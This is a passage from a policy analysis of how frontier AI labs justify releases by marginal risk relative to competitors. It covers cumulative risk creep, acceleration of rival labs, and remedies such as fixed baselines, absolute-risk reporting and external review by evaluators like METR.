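Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold all five liable. A lab that drops a safeguard because of a competitor would also struggle to claim that it hadn't foreseen the danger, since it had once guarded against it.

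### How small increases add up

Risk can build up across releases even when labs assess each one correctly. Suppose each release raises the total risk by 2 percent of its previous level, and every lab considers 2 percent negligible. After ten releases, the total risk is about 22 percent higher (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), and after twenty it is about 49 percent higher, although nobody approved an increase of more than 2 percent at a time.

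Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned of "risk creep". The risk could build quickly. Zhang and colleagues counted more than one comparable or better competing release every two weeks, and at that rate ten releases take less than five months. Not all of them would raise the risk, but a lab that compares its model only with the latest competitor would miss the combined increase from any that did.

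If one lab drops a burdensome safeguard, several others may also drop theirs at once to avoid falling behind. People would probably notice this sooner than a gradual decline, and might object in time to reverse it.

### Whether acceleration adds up in the same way

Labs have few written rules about speeding up their rivals, and none of the clauses that Williams and colleagues reproduce from six companies' frameworks covers it. Anthropic must discuss the benefits of advancing the frontier when it relies on marginal risk, but it doesn't have to estimate how many months a release would save a competitor. In October 2024, it removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less dangerous models because those models couldn't yet do catastrophic harm. That was a reasonable decision about misuse, but it didn't address how much rivals could gain.

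Small contributions to acceleration can be even more misleading than small contributions to risk. Suppose five labs release similar models one week apart, starting in week 0. A sixth lab needs 12 weeks to absorb any of them and would develop a similar model on its own in week 52. With the releases, it has one in week 12. Without the first release, it would have learned from the second and finished in week 13. By this measure, the first release saved it one week and each of the other four saved it nothing, although the five together saved it 40 weeks.

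In the risk example, multiplying the ten increases together would give the total. Here the separate effects add up to one week, so even five accurate estimates would leave out the other 39. The sixth lab is delayed by one week if only the first lab waits ten weeks, and by ten weeks if all five do.

A lab's release may speed up a rival only slightly, either because the rival would soon have succeeded on its own or because it would soon have learned from another lab's release. If the sixth lab had been about to finish by itself in week 13, the five releases together would have saved it only one week, and none of the five labs would have had much reason to wait. If the effect is small only because another lab will release next week, the labs could achieve much more by waiting together. A lab that says its release "adds little" should therefore say which reason it means.

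The total speedup can also be smaller than the sum of the speedups from each release. If ten releases each bring a rival's next model forward by a week, the rival may end up less than ten weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because some of the early gains may fade.

### Proposed repairs

Labs can prevent gradual erosion by measuring every release against the same date. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 5 percent, the ten labs in the risk example would exceed the limit at the third release, when the total increase reached 6.1 percent. Anthropic already uses a similar approach to assess the risk of new biological and chemical weapons. It considers whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, competitors'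 later releases can't make the model look harmless.

Comparing with a fixed date shows how far the total has risen, but not what to do about it. The third lab in the example would exceed the limit although it caused only a third of the increase, and the first two would already have released their models. The labs or a regulator would need to divide up the permitted increase in advance. For measuring acceleration, a fixed date is less useful than a comparison with what would happen if all the labs covered by a rule waited together.

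Labs could also compare themselves with the best competitor instead of the worst. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This standard is also relative, but a careless competitor can't lower it.

Another remedy is to report absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This makes it harder to obscure a dangerous level of total risk by reporting only a small increase. But catastrophes are rare and absolute risk is hard to measure, and Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high enough to require the fuller analysis. Reporting the absolute risk also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

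Outside reviewers could check a lab's judgement if they see the evidence in time. Anthropic must seek external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The board could therefore approve a decision before they finish, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed first. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, nearly four months after the 15 July cut-off for the models it assessed. That was too late to inform the release of those models, though the review could inform later decisions.

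Evaluators who work inside the labs might be faster. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to what employees have. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. METR therefore works with both companies and could, with their permission, compare capabilities and safeguards that neither can see at the other. It could also help date a rival's unreleased work, which is the hardest part of estimating acceleration.

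An evaluator that told one lab about a rival's progress would need strict limits on what it shared. Anthropic already redacts METR's findings to avoid helping competitors. The evaluator could answer a narrow question, such as whether a rival is within three months of a capability, without describing the rival's methods. But if the answer was yes, the lab would still learn that its competitor was close, and might launch sooner as a result.
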